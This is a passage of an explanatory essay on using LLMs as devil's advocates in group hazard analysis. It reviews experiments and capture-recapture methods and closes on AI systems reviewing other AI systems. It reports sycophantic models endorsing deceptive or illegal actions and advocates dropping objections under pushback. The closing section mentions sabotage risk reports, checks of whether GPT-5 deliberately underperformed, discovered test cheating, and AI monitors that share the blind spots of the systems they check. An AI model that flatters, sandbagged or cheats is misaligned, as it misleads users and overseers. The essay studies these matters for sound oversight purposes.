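A devil's advocate seems less effective than somebody who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant discussed a compensation case with what seemed to be three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some versions the third argued for a high sum, either from conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from what they believed about the speaker.

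Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that an assigned advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. In a follow-up, they measured the number and quality of the solutions people found. Some participants knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and some didn't know. A sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate, which suggests that being assigned an argument makes an advocate less stimulating even when the advocate believes it.

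Charlan Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't really argue with a devil's advocate, who is only pretending. She also says that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that one challenger frees the others to think, even if the challenger is wrong. An AI might therefore still help by breaking the unanimity.

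Real disagreement also changes what information a group looks for. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues divided 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone preferred the same option, and in others one member preferred a different one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports their favourite option, and a member who really preferred a different one countered this better than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was an important factor, which suggests that real disagreement works by making people less sure of themselves.

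Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that devil's advocacy reduces this bias, but less than real disagreement does. They found that the bias is stronger under a directive leader and when people have to justify a decision that might turn out to be objectively wrong. At the plant, a manager chairs the team, and whether the tank overflows will show if the team was right, so the team should expect to overrate reassuring evidence.

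The manager should first ask whether anyone disagrees with the draft. If an operator privately doubts that a repaired valve is enough, the team will probably learn more from those doubts than from an objection by an assigned devil's advocate.

### What an AI can and can't change

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which people who played devil's advocate felt that the role threatened their self-esteem and their place in the group. A maintenance planner who spends an hour criticizing the manager's draft, for example, still has to ask that manager for overtime the next morning. An LLM doesn't have this problem. It can also raise dozens of objections without tiring, but the team will become less patient as they accumulate.

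An LLM doesn't solve the problem of sincerity. Chiang and colleagues hoped it could present "genuine opposing viewpoints", but they had told it which side to take. Everyone in the room knows it would have argued the opposite if the manager had typed a different instruction. In that respect it is very similar to Nemeth's assigned advocate.

There is also a statistical reason to value sincere objections more. Suppose that one draft in five has a serious flaw, and that the safety officer objects to 60% of flawed drafts and 10% of sound ones. When the safety officer objects, the chance of a serious flaw rises from 20% to 60%:

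(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

An LLM told to object will object to every draft, so if a draft had a 20% chance of being wrong, the fact that the LLM objected doesn't change that chance. The objection may still be right, but the team has to check what it says to find out.

The team can get something closer to a sincere objection by giving an LLM the facts in a fresh chat, without the draft, and asking whether deliveries can safely start. If it answers that a working valve isn't enough, it has disagreed without being told to. It isn't clear that people would respond to this as they do to a colleague who believes the objection, but the disagreement would at least be some evidence of a problem.

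### An AI that argues against another AI

In the earlier experiment with COMPAS, groups followed an AI's wrong predictions more often than individuals did. Chiang and colleagues then tried to correct this with a devil's advocate. They recruited 350 people online, who worked in 120 groups of two or three on the same task of predicting whether defendants would reoffend.

The AI adviser, RiskComp, was a conventional prediction program that the researchers deliberately weakened by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences from its training data. It was right about 66% of the time overall but only 48% of the time on such defendants. Participants practised only on cases similar to the training data, so they had no warning that the program would do badly on others.

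In each of eight cases, group members made their own predictions, saw RiskComp's, discussed the case by chat and then voted. Some groups had no devil's advocate, and the others had one of four versions that ran on GPT-3.5. Each version argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first opinion, and either posted three short objections at the start or took part throughout. The interactive versions checked every chat message and challenged any argument for the position they opposed.

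Only the interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp significantly raised accuracy. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations of the groups' results on each case (p = 0.047), which is at most about seven percentage points, or roughly half an extra correct judgment per eight defendants.

This is weak evidence because the researchers made 12 main comparisons. They compared each of the four advocates with no advocate on three outcomes: accuracy, following RiskComp when it was right, and following it when it was wrong. If no advocate had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The comparisons overlap, so that figure is only a guide. But even if only the four tests of accuracy count, the usual correction would require a p-value below 0.0125.

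The improvement came mainly on familiar types of defendant. On unfamiliar ones, where RiskComp was most often wrong and an objector could have been most useful, the advocate didn't reliably reduce overreliance. Chiang and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 had received RiskComp's prediction but no information about the data RiskComp was trained on. If it had been told which defendants were missing from those data, it could have given the group a specific reason for doubt. Likewise, an LLM at the plant that has been told the alarm log covers only the summer can make a much better objection than one that can only question whether the data are reliable.

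A group can't learn which advice to reject from an advocate that always objects. RiskComp was right on 56% of the cases in the pool the researchers sampled from, so a group that always sided with the advocate would have been right only 44% of the time. If the advocate helped, it was by making people think. Groups with an interactive advocate that argued against RiskComp did at least write about 198 more words, and the evidence for this result is much stronger (p < 0.001).

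These groups also rated their own performance lowest, at 4.1 out of 5, and found their teammates' information less useful than groups without an advocate did (3.8 against 4.4). If the gain in accuracy is real, the most accurate groups gave themselves the lowest ratings. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made people uncomfortable. Some discomfort may be necessary, since real disagreement seems to work partly by lowering confidence, but people may also have felt bad simply because the advocate was annoying.

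In the chat logs, some participants called the AI devil's advocate's questions interesting, and it corrected a few misunderstandings about the defendants. But it also repeated arguments until people decided to ignore it, and asked about facts that weren't in the profiles. When it urged one group to look beyond a man's criminal record, a participant answered that he had 19 earlier crimes and that there was "no time to rethink".

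The advocates that opposed the majority had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. Perhaps GPT-3.5's arguments were too weak to change anyone's mind, or perhaps people became defensive when it attacked their own opinions, whereas nobody in the group had to defend RiskComp. But the direct comparison between opposing the majority and opposing RiskComp wasn't quite significant (p = 0.064), and only 17 groups had the interactive advocate against the majority, so it's too early to rule that version out. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and a current model would repeat itself less and could make better use of the facts of a case.

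### Helping a junior member to disagree

RiskComp had no authority over anyone, whereas the operator has to disagree with a manager. Even mediocre objections from an AI might make it easier for the operator to speak up.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested an AI devil's advocate with 48 people in South Korea. Each of the 12 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior". In 20-minute chats, they chose an employee to promote and a company to hire. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one. The seniors could also withhold a quarter of the junior's expected pay, which gave the junior a reason to keep quiet. Everyone got the full amount in the end. In one of the two tasks, GPT-4o posted a polite counterargument after about every eight messages.

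Both seniors and juniors were significantly more satisfied when the AI took part. On a seven-point scale, juniors' satisfaction with the process rose from 3.9 to 4.7, and their satisfaction with the decision rose from 4.1 to 5.0. One junior said the AI had helped them feel less alone in disagreeing. But juniors' psychological safety, the sense that it is safe to speak up, rose only from 3.7 to 4.1, which was not a significant increase. With 12 juniors, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

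In October 2026, the team published a larger study with 96 people in 24 groups, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). Half of the groups received the same AI counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also send private messages to GPT-4o, which reworded them and posted them as its own opinions. It mixed them with its own counterarguments so that the seniors couldn't tell them apart. Only the junior knew about this. In an earlier description of the design, *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025), the team had expected the private messaging to make juniors feel safer.

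The table gives the juniors' average answers. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from discussions without AI, before any correction for the number of comparisons.

| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments plus reworded messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17* |
| Feeling marginalized (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92* | 4.42* |
| Overall experience (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92* | 2.92* |
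| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709* |

Rewording the juniors' messages clearly backfired. The juniors felt less safe, more marginalized and less influential, although they wrote more. The study made 32 such comparisons for juniors alone, and the increase in writing was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other three effects (p < 0.001) remain significant even under a strict correction.

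Plain counterarguments had a smaller effect. Juniors were more satisfied with the decision, and this result would also remain significant after a strict correction. They were less marginalized too, but that result would lose significance under the same correction. Their sense of safety and influence did not change significantly.

The two studies probably don't count as separate evidence about plain counterarguments, because the later one very likely includes the 12 groups from 2025. Both papers report the same average (4.08) and standard deviation (2.15) for juniors' safety with plain counterarguments, and some of the interview answers are nearly the same.

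The interviews help to explain why rewording failed. Several seniors ignored messages because they came from an AI. This did the junior no harm when GPT-4o posted a general counterargument, but when it posted the junior's own idea, the junior had to watch in silence as the seniors ignored it. One junior found this intimidating. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn, by which time the discussion might have moved on. Some worried about who would be responsible if the AI's version of their idea changed the outcome.

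In a risk team, rewording could also cause harm by hiding where a fact came from. Suppose an operator reports that the night shift silences the alarm, and an LLM posts this as "Could staff be silencing the alarm?" The engineer may take it for a stock question and move on, without learning that somebody has seen it happen. It would be safer for the LLM to ask everybody how the alarm works at night and let the operator answer directly.

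Anonymity may still be worthwhile where people risk severe punishment for speaking. In that case, Lee and colleagues suggest letting senders edit the AI's wording and choose when it appears. They also think a message might carry more weight if the group knew it came from a person, even an unnamed one. But in a team of five, the others would easily guess who sent a message about the night shift.

These results don't show that the groups decided better, because the tasks had no correct answer. The counterarguments made the discussion more pleasant for juniors but left the decisions largely unchanged, and the groups followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

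### Whether an advocate widens the list of scenarios

An objection to a conclusion is different from a new scenario. If a team uses an LLM to question its estimate that the alarm fails to warn anyone on 8% of deliveries, it may change the figure, but it is still analysing the same accident.

Suppose instead that the LLM's question is what happens in a power cut. The alarm and the valve both need mains electricity, but the tanker's engine powers its pump. If one delivery in 1,000 coincides with a power cut, and the tanker brings too much solvent on 3% of deliveries, power cuts alone cause an overflow on about 1 delivery in 33,000. The total risk rises from 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 13,000. The team could have debated the 8% without finding this, because the team had assumed in its draft that the alarm and the valve fail independently.

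Most of these experiments did not count the scenarios or options that teams considered, so they cannot show whether devil's advocates lead teams to consider more of them.

| Study | Devil's advocate | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Schweiger and colleagues | People | Quality of decisions, re-examination of assumptions, acceptance |
| Valacich and Schwenk | People | Number of alternative solutions, quality of the choice |
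| Nemeth and colleagues | People | Number and quality of solutions |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | People | Bias in the search for information |
| Chiang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Accuracy, reliance on AI, length of discussion, ratings |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 and 2026 | GPT-4o | Ratings of safety, satisfaction and workload; amount of text (2026) |

The three AI papers therefore don't answer the question. Chiang's groups had only two answers to choose from, and Lee's had three. The closest measure is in the 2026 study, where participants rated the diversity of opinion in their discussions. Juniors' ratings rose by about one point with plain counterarguments, but the increase wasn't significant. A group can also feel open-minded without having thought of anything new.

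The findings of the two studies of human advocates that did count ideas can both be true. Valacich and Schwenk found more alternatives with a devil's advocate, and Nemeth and colleagues found that an advocate did worse than a sincere dissenter. An assigned advocate may be better than relying on an expert but still worse than a sincere dissenter. Neither study was about hazards, and a risk team has to keep looking after its first find, unlike a group that needs only one good solution.

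An AI could well widen the list of risks. It can look for other possible causes of each of forty scenarios, which a human advocate would find too tedious. It can also raise possibilities that a person might be embarrassed to mention because they sound silly. In the 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, a junior member said the AI drew attention to options the group had overlooked. Some of the LLMs in *Beyond Words* found valid risks that the human experts had missed.

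But an AI could also narrow the discussion. LLMs tend to draw on the same common knowledge, so the same few objections may come up in every meeting, such as that the data may be unreliable, staff may need more training, or the team should consider the human factor. A team soon learns to answer these without thinking. Meanwhile, it spends its time on the parts the draft covers, such as the hose and the valve.

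Sycophancy makes this worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026). In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a relationship.

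Cheng and colleagues studied personal behaviour, not hazard analysis. An LLM told to object can't simply agree, so sycophancy is more likely to appear after the team replies. If the engineer writes that the plant has never had a power cut during a delivery, a sycophantic LLM may thank the engineer and drop the subject, though ten years without one would prove little. Seniors in the 2026 study by Lee and colleagues noticed that the AI's position sometimes shifted with the group's consensus, which made it less credible.

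An advocate that gives in too easily can leave a team worse off than having no advocate. The file shows that somebody challenged the draft and that the team had an answer, so the manager signs with more confidence. Nemeth's earlier experiment suggests that people similarly respond to an assigned objection by thinking of more arguments for their own view.

The participants' ratings are another reason for suspicion. Schweiger's managers were less willing to accept a decision after a proper argument, and Chiang's most accurate groups thought poorly of their own work. Lee's groups, by contrast, were happier with decisions that the AI had hardly changed. The tasks were very different, so this comparison can't settle anything, but a team's satisfaction isn't a reliable sign that the advocate worked.

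The effect probably depends on what the LLM is told to do. If told to attack the draft, it will probably leave the list of scenarios about the same length and may make the team more attached to it. An LLM told to find missing scenarios can make the list longer, though people will have to remove the ones that can't happen at the plant. The evidence for both claims is indirect.

### Target, timing, persistence and model

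The manager could therefore give the LLM two separate jobs. The first is to look for scenarios that would make the draft wrong even if every figure in it were right, such as a single event that disables both the alarm and the valve. The second is to challenge particular assumptions and state what evidence would settle each one. For example, "The log covers only the summer, so check whether the night shift silences the alarm more often in winter" is more useful than "The alarm figure is uncertain" because the team can act on it.

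If an AI wrote part of the draft, that part is a good one to challenge first. Chiang's results slightly favor this, and nobody on the team will feel attacked. When the LLM has to question a colleague's estimate, it should identify the assumption without naming the colleague.

The AI should look for missing scenarios before the team closes its list, since teams tend to add late ideas without comparing them with the others. It should challenge assumptions after everyone has written down an estimate, but before the manager announces a conclusion that people would have to defend. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues had the AI step in every eight messages, but they now suggest that it should do so when a group agrees very quickly, repeats its agreement without new evidence or is about to vote. In Chiang's live chat experiment, GPT-3.5 took so long to prepare its replies that the conversation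 had sometimes moved on. A team that meets in person could run the LLM during a coffee break and read its three best objections aloud.

The team should try using an AI as devil's advocate on a less important analysis before relying on it in a safety review of a solvent tank. The managers in Schweiger's study became better and quicker at structured argument with practice.

Deciding how long the AI should persist is harder. Chiang's interactive advocates reduced reliance on wrong advice slightly more than those that spoke only at the start, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063). A senior in the 2025 study found the AI useful as a trigger at first but increasingly ignored it. A reasonable rule is that an objection stays open until somebody answers it with a fact or agrees to find one, after which the LLM doesn't repeat it. The question about power cuts, for example, would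 stay open if somebody replied "We've always done it this way", but a wiring diagram showing that the valve closes when it loses power would settle it.

Somebody also has to make sure the team answers the objections. Lee and colleagues suggest asking each member for a short reply, or for a new rating, before the group votes. At the plant, each person could write one line on whether the power cut changes their estimate. This takes a few minutes and gives the operator another chance to mention something the LLM couldn't have known. The record should then state what the team changed or checked because of each objection, since an entry such as "challenged by AI, no issues found" is of very little use.

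The choice of model matters, and the experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are a poor guide to it. If an LLM helped to write the draft, the advocate, like any second model, should come from a different developer. The plant can also run a small test with old analyses whose weaknesses it already knows. The manager removes an important scenario from one analysis, leaves another intact, and asks each candidate model to criticize both. A good advocate finds the missing scenario and doesn't invent a serious problem in the sound analysis. The manager then replies, with no evidence, that the team has already looked into the problem. A suitable model asks to see the maintenance record instead of immediately apologizing, and drops its objection once it has read the record.

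## Checking whether the team's view has narrowed

To find out whether AI narrowed the tank analysis, an inspector needs the team's working papers. The file that the plant keeps after the manager signs off contains only one list of scenarios, one estimate for each and a conclusion that everybody accepted. An inspector who opens it a year later can't tell whether the operator reported "overflow while the alarm is silenced" from the night shift or an LLM suggested it and five people kept it. An estimate of 5% may be a compromise between people who started at 2% and 13%, or an AI's suggestion that nobody questioned. The file also omits the points that the team dropped.

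### What to write down

The most valuable records are each person's first list and first estimates, saved before that person sees an AI's answer or a colleague's. Nobody can reconstruct these later, because people who have read a good answer can't reliably say what they would have written without it. Members should also note any AI they used on their own, or the team will mistake a list from a private chat for independent work.

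For every AI session, the plant should save the prompt, the documents supplied, the name and version of the model, the full answer, the time, and the names of the people who saw the answer. The plant can't rely on entering the same prompt again a year later, because the developer may have replaced the model by then.

Someone then merges the lists into a grid, with a row for each scenario and a column for each person and each AI session, and marks which scenarios each one listed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes the same grid for software inspections, in which several people separately read a document and look for defects. Most of the checks below need only this grid.

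The team also has to record each point it dropped, why, and who decided. The reason should be one a reviewer can check, such as "The brake interlock stops the driver pulling away with the hose attached, tested in May", rather than "Not credible". If people would rather not have their names next to a doubt, the team can leave the names out, but it should still record whether the point came from somebody who had seen the problem happen.

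### Overlap, spread and origin

A reviewer can calculate a few simple measures from these records. The table uses two earlier examples, the five lists of ten scenarios and the three estimates of how often the night shift silences the alarm.

| Measure | Without AI | With the same AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Different scenarios per analyst | 34 / 5 = 6.8 | 22 / 5 = 4.4 |
| Scenarios shared by an average pair of lists | 2.8 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
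| Standard deviation of the three estimates | 4.5 points | 2.3 points |

All three measures can change for harmless reasons. The number of different scenarios per analyst falls as a team grows, because the sixth person repeats more than the second did, so a fair comparison needs teams of the same size and the same amount of time. Lists also overlap more when a system is simple. And the estimates would have converged just as much if everybody had read the alarm log. The reviewer should therefore check what people moved towards and why. If they all moved towards the AI's 5% and nobody gave a new reason, the narrower spread is no evidence that the estimate has improved.

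Ratios are better for comparing estimates of rare events. Estimates of one overflow in 20 years and one in 200 years differ by a factor of ten. If they become one in 80 and one in 120 after the team has seen an AI's answer, the factor has shrunk to 1.5, though the change looks tiny in percentage points.

The origin of each scenario is also worth tracking. When the five people wrote first and the AI then looked for gaps, the merged list of 37 scenarios had 30 from people only, four from both and three from the AI only. Suppose the final report keeps all seven that the AI suggested, but only 13 of the 30 from people only. The 17 that were dropped may have been minor, but somebody should read them to make sure, paying most attention to those that only one person listed.

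This breakdown works only if people wrote their lists before seeing the AI's answer. Otherwise, the reviewer can't tell which of the AI's seven suggestions the team would have thought of anyway.

None of these measures has an obvious threshold for concern. The plant can compare a new analysis with earlier ones, but even a wide variety of scenarios doesn't show how many the team has missed.

### Estimating how many scenarios are missing

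Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and later catching a second batch. If half of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. This method is called capture-recapture. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates its first use in software inspection to 1992. In an inspection, each inspector's list of defects counts as a catch.

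Two analysts examine the tank separately. One finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second analyst has found half of the first analyst's hazards. If that person finds half of all hazards in general, the 15 on their own list are half of the total, so there are about 30:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of hazards they share. Together the analysts have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 hazards, so about five are missing.

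The estimate depends heavily on who decides whether two hazards are the same. If the reviewer overlooks two matches, m falls to 8 and the estimate rises to 37.5. If the reviewer wrongly matches two pairs, m rises to 12 and the estimate falls to 25, so the analysts would seem to have found 23 of 25 hazards. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) compares false matches to a known problem in ecology, where researchers misidentify animals. The team should settle its matching rule before it counts. Similarity scores from text embeddings are too crude to decide which hazards match.

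The formula also assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find, but with a solvent tank, a burst hose is much easier to think of than a power cut. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated what happens when this assumption fails. Their simulation had two inspectors check a document with 30 defects, under 48 combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty, each run 1,000 times. After each run, they used the estimate to decide whether the inspectors had found enough defects or the document needed another inspection.

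In one combination, both inspectors were very skilled, but 20 of the defects were hard to find and ten were easy. Each inspector had an 8% chance of spotting a hard defect and a 72% chance of spotting an easy one. Together they would typically find 12 defects and estimate a total of about 14, because both had found mostly the same easy ones. The right decision was to inspect again, since 18 defects were still missing, but the estimate led to that decision in only 2% of the runs. No AI was involved, and the inspectors never influenced each other.

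Even so, El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend a version of the formula by the statistician Douglas Chapman, because it usually led to better decisions than the common practice of never inspecting anything twice:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

It gives 29.5 for the two analysts. It also works when the lists have nothing in common, in which case the simple formula would divide by zero. That happens in practice. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) tested several estimators on lists of defects that software professionals at NASA had found in documents. All the defects in those documents came to light in later development. The simple formula gave no estimate for 29% of the possible pairs of inspectors. The corresponding method for groups of three failed 2% of the time.

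More analysts also make the estimate more accurate. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues found in 2001 that all the methods they tested were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors, and that the methods mostly underestimated the number of defects. They recommend the "jackknife", which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Its simplest version counts the scenarios that appear on only one list, multiplies their number by (k − 1)/k for k analysts, and adds the result to the total number of different scenarios found. The five people who worked without AI found 34 scenarios, 24 of which were on only one list, so the estimate is 34 + 24 × 4/5, or about 53.

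### When the analysts have seen the same AI list

Two other analysts start from the same AI answer. One finds 20 hazards, the other finds 18, and 15 are on both lists. The last row of the table assumes that the tank actually has 35 hazards.

| | Separate work | Same AI list |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on each list | 20 and 15 | 20 and 18 |
| Hazards on both lists | 10 | 15 |
| Hazards found in total | 25 | 23 |
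| Estimated total | 30 | 24 |
| Estimated scenario coverage | 83% | 96% |
| Real scenario coverage | 71% | 66% |

The analysts with the AI list have found fewer hazards but look much closer to finishing. If the plant's rule were to stop at 70% coverage, both teams could stop based on the estimates, even though the team with the AI list has not actually reached 70%.

The estimate for that team also looks more certain. Chapman's version comes with a formula for its variance, which *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) sets out in an appendix:

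variance = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

The 95% range is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. For separate work, this gives about 23 to 36 hazards, which includes the true 35. With the AI list, it gives 22 to 26.

The calculation treats every shared hazard as evidence that few remain to be found. This makes sense if the analysts searched separately, but if both copied a hazard from the same LLM answer, the match shows only that they read the same answer. In the extreme case, two people copy the same 20 hazards from an LLM and add nothing. The formula then estimates a total of 20 × 20 / 20 = 20 hazards, so the list appears complete.

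The jackknife doesn't solve this. When all five people began with the LLM's seven suggestions, they listed 22 scenarios, 15 of which were on only one person's list. The estimated total is 22 + 15 × 4/5 = 34, the number the team without AI had already found. By this method, both teams seem to have covered about 64% of the scenarios.

People who use capture-recapture have long known about this weakness, because sources can influence one another without any AI. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, note that software inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, so estimates of the remaining faults are too low. Chun (2006), in *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model*, accounted for correlations between inspectors and got better results in a numerical analysis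 than with methods that assume independence. Official registers have the same problem. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes how, after a fatal accident at work in Norway, the doctor may learn that the police and the labour inspectorate are involved and so record the death as work-related. The case then appears in several registers without having been identified independently for each one.

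Dependence can also make the estimate far too high. This happens if the engineer looks only at pumps and the operator only at procedures, because their lists will hardly overlap. El-Emam and Laitenberger advise that inspectors should neither look for different kinds of defect nor share a specialization.

If the team saved the AI's answer, a reviewer can partly correct the estimate. Suppose the answer contains 12 of the 15 shared hazards, and both analysts kept all 12. Setting those aside leaves eight hazards on one list and six on the other, with three in common, which gives an estimate of 8 × 6 / 3 = 16. Adding back the 12 raises the total from 24 to 28, which is better but still too low.

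A third person can help more. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease registers, recommends at least three sources, because a dependence between two of them can only be assessed with another one. At the plant, the operator could list hazards without having seen the AI's answer. Say the operator finds 14, and the two analysts with the AI list had nine of them:

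| The operator's 14 hazards | On the second analyst's list | Not on it |
|---|---|---|
| On the first analyst's list | 6 | 2 |
| Not on it | 1 | 5 |

The second analyst found six of the eight hazards that the first had found (75%), but only one of the six that the first had missed (17%). If the two analysts had searched independently and all hazards were equally easy to find, these shares would be about the same. The gap could come from the AI's list or from some hazards being easier to spot, but either way the estimate of 24 is too low.

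The operator's list also gives a better estimate of the total number of hazards. The two analysts had nine of its 14 hazards, or 64%. If the analysts' 23 hazards are 64% of the total, there are about 36. This figure is rough because the lists are so short, and the 95% range extends to 44. It will also be too low if the operator overlooks the same things as the LLM. Still, the check took one person an hour and revealed a gap that the overlap between the AI-assisted lists had hidden.

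A team can therefore trust the method more when it suggests that hazards remain than when it suggests that the search is complete. If people have looked for the same kinds of hazard and the estimate is well above the number found, they should keep looking. If the estimate is close to the number found, they may be finished, or they may all have missed the same things. *What Prediction Markets Can See* similarly uses its own estimate as a diagnostic rather than a real total, because its two search methods probably tend to find the same items.

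### A trial the plant can run on itself

None of this shows whether the plant's way of using AI causes the narrowing. A team that asks an LLM about its most complicated equipment will have longer lists simply because that equipment is complicated. To separate the AI's effect from the equipment's, the plant would have to decide at random who gets the AI and when.

Four people could analyse a series of small cases, such as a forklift route, a boiler restart or the unloading of a different chemical. For each case, the safety officer draws lots to split them into two pairs. One pair can use the LLM from the start, and the other must write and save individual lists before opening it. Nobody talks to anyone else until the lists are finished. Drawing lots each time keeps the engineer from always working under the same rule. The lists saved before the AI is opened also show roughly what two people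 find without it, though in less time. Testing all four working orders would take far more cases, so it makes sense to start with the two that the plant is most likely to use.

The safety officer then pools each pair's lists and compares the pools, since a pool could be narrower even if the individual lists are longer. An outside panel, perhaps three engineers from another site, sets the standard by listing the hazards of each case without using the LLM on trial. If they used it, the AI-assisted lists would match theirs more closely and look more complete than they are. The panel also judges which of the pairs' other scenarios are valid and adds those to the standard, because either pair may find something the panel missed. Before the panel judges them, somebody should rewrite all the entries in one plain style so that the panel can't recognize the AI's wording.

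The number of cases depends on how much the gap between the pairs varies from one case to the next. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the plant needs about

cases = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the gap / difference to detect)² + 2

| Standard deviation of the gap in coverage | To detect a difference of 10 points | To detect a difference of 5 points |
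|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 20 cases | 73 cases |
| 20 points | 34 cases | 128 cases |

The plant won't know the standard deviation beforehand, but five or six practice cases would give a rough estimate. Twenty cases at two hours each would take four people 160 person-hours in total, plus the panel's time. That is a lot for a small plant, so several sites might share the work.

If more people take part, the reviewer can combine their lists as the NASA study did. Its researchers used individual lists to form every possible "virtual" meeting of two to six people. Six lists, for example, give 20 different groups of three. This is a good way to see how coverage grows with team size, but the plant still needs just as many cases, because the 20 groups are made up of the same six people looking at the same document. Likewise, 30 hazards in one case don't count as 30 separate tests.

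Later incidents would be a more convincing standard than a panel, but they take too long to accumulate. If 20% of incidents were on only one pair's list and 5% were on only the other's, the plant would need about 85 incidents to detect the difference reliably. At ten incidents and near misses a year, that would take more than eight years, and by then the LLM would be long out of date. The incidents would also be a biased sample, because the plant will fix the hazards that either pair listed, so later accidents will mostly be ones that both pairs missed.

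A quicker check uses old accidents at other sites. The analysts get the documents as they stood the day before the accident, and the reviewer checks whether the risks they list include what happened. The accidents have to be unknown to the analysts and never publicly reported, since the LLM may have been trained on a published report.

Whatever the standard, the plant should count missed serious scenarios separately from average coverage. In *The Flattening*, an essay for a student prize at Cambridge, Hatmi (2026) suggests why averages may mislead. In a simulated company of 200 people who use AI without any rules, average errors fall by 38% but losses in the worst quarters rise by 56%, because everyone makes the same mistake as the AI. Requiring people to record their own judgement before they consult the AI removes more than half of the added risk in the simulation.

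These figures aren't evidence about real companies, and Hatmi calls the simulation a stress test, not a forecast. Hatmi assumed that a crisis comes in 8% of quarters and that the AI becomes less reliable just when the crisis strikes, which accounts for much of the result. But the simulation does show a practical difficulty for any trial. If crises were that rare, a company would have about an even chance of going two years without one, and its records would look excellent. The plant's 20 cases may also be too few to reveal a problem. Even if the pairs that started with the AI missed no serious scenario in any of them, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14% of cases.

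## Using AI help to oversee AI systems

An LLM that helps a team to analyse an AI system may share that system's flaws, a problem that doesn't arise when the team analyses a solvent tank. Suppose the plant's managers want an AI agent to run the unloading by reading the level sensor and starting and stopping the pump. The safety officer asks a chat assistant that runs on the same model to list what could go wrong. If that model treats a steady sensor reading as proof that the level is steady, the agent will keep pumping when the sensor sticks, and the assistant may well leave stuck sensors off its list for the same reason.

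AI developers and the people who check their work face this problem on a larger scale. Developers publish risk reports on their own models. An early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not negligible. Anthropic published it with one internal review and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing a large majority of the code that went into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), so the company was relying heavily on the models whose risks it had to judge.

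Outside reviewers use AI too. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI reviewed the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote out during tests. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also uncovered many cases of cheating. People would have needed far longer to read the reasoning.

### Why the assistant's approval is weak evidence

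Suppose that one AI system in five has a serious flaw, and that a reviewer overlooks 30% of serious flaws but never raises a false alarm. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 20% to 7%:

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 0.07

Now suppose the reviewer is an AI that can't detect half of the possible flaws because it shares the system's blind spots. It overlooks all of that half and 30% of the rest, or 65% in total, so its approval lowers the chance of a flaw only to 14%. If three copies of it all approve, the chance is still 11%, even if they err independently on the flaws they can detect. Approval from three reviewers that each overlook 65% of flaws but have unrelated blind spots would lower it to about 6%.

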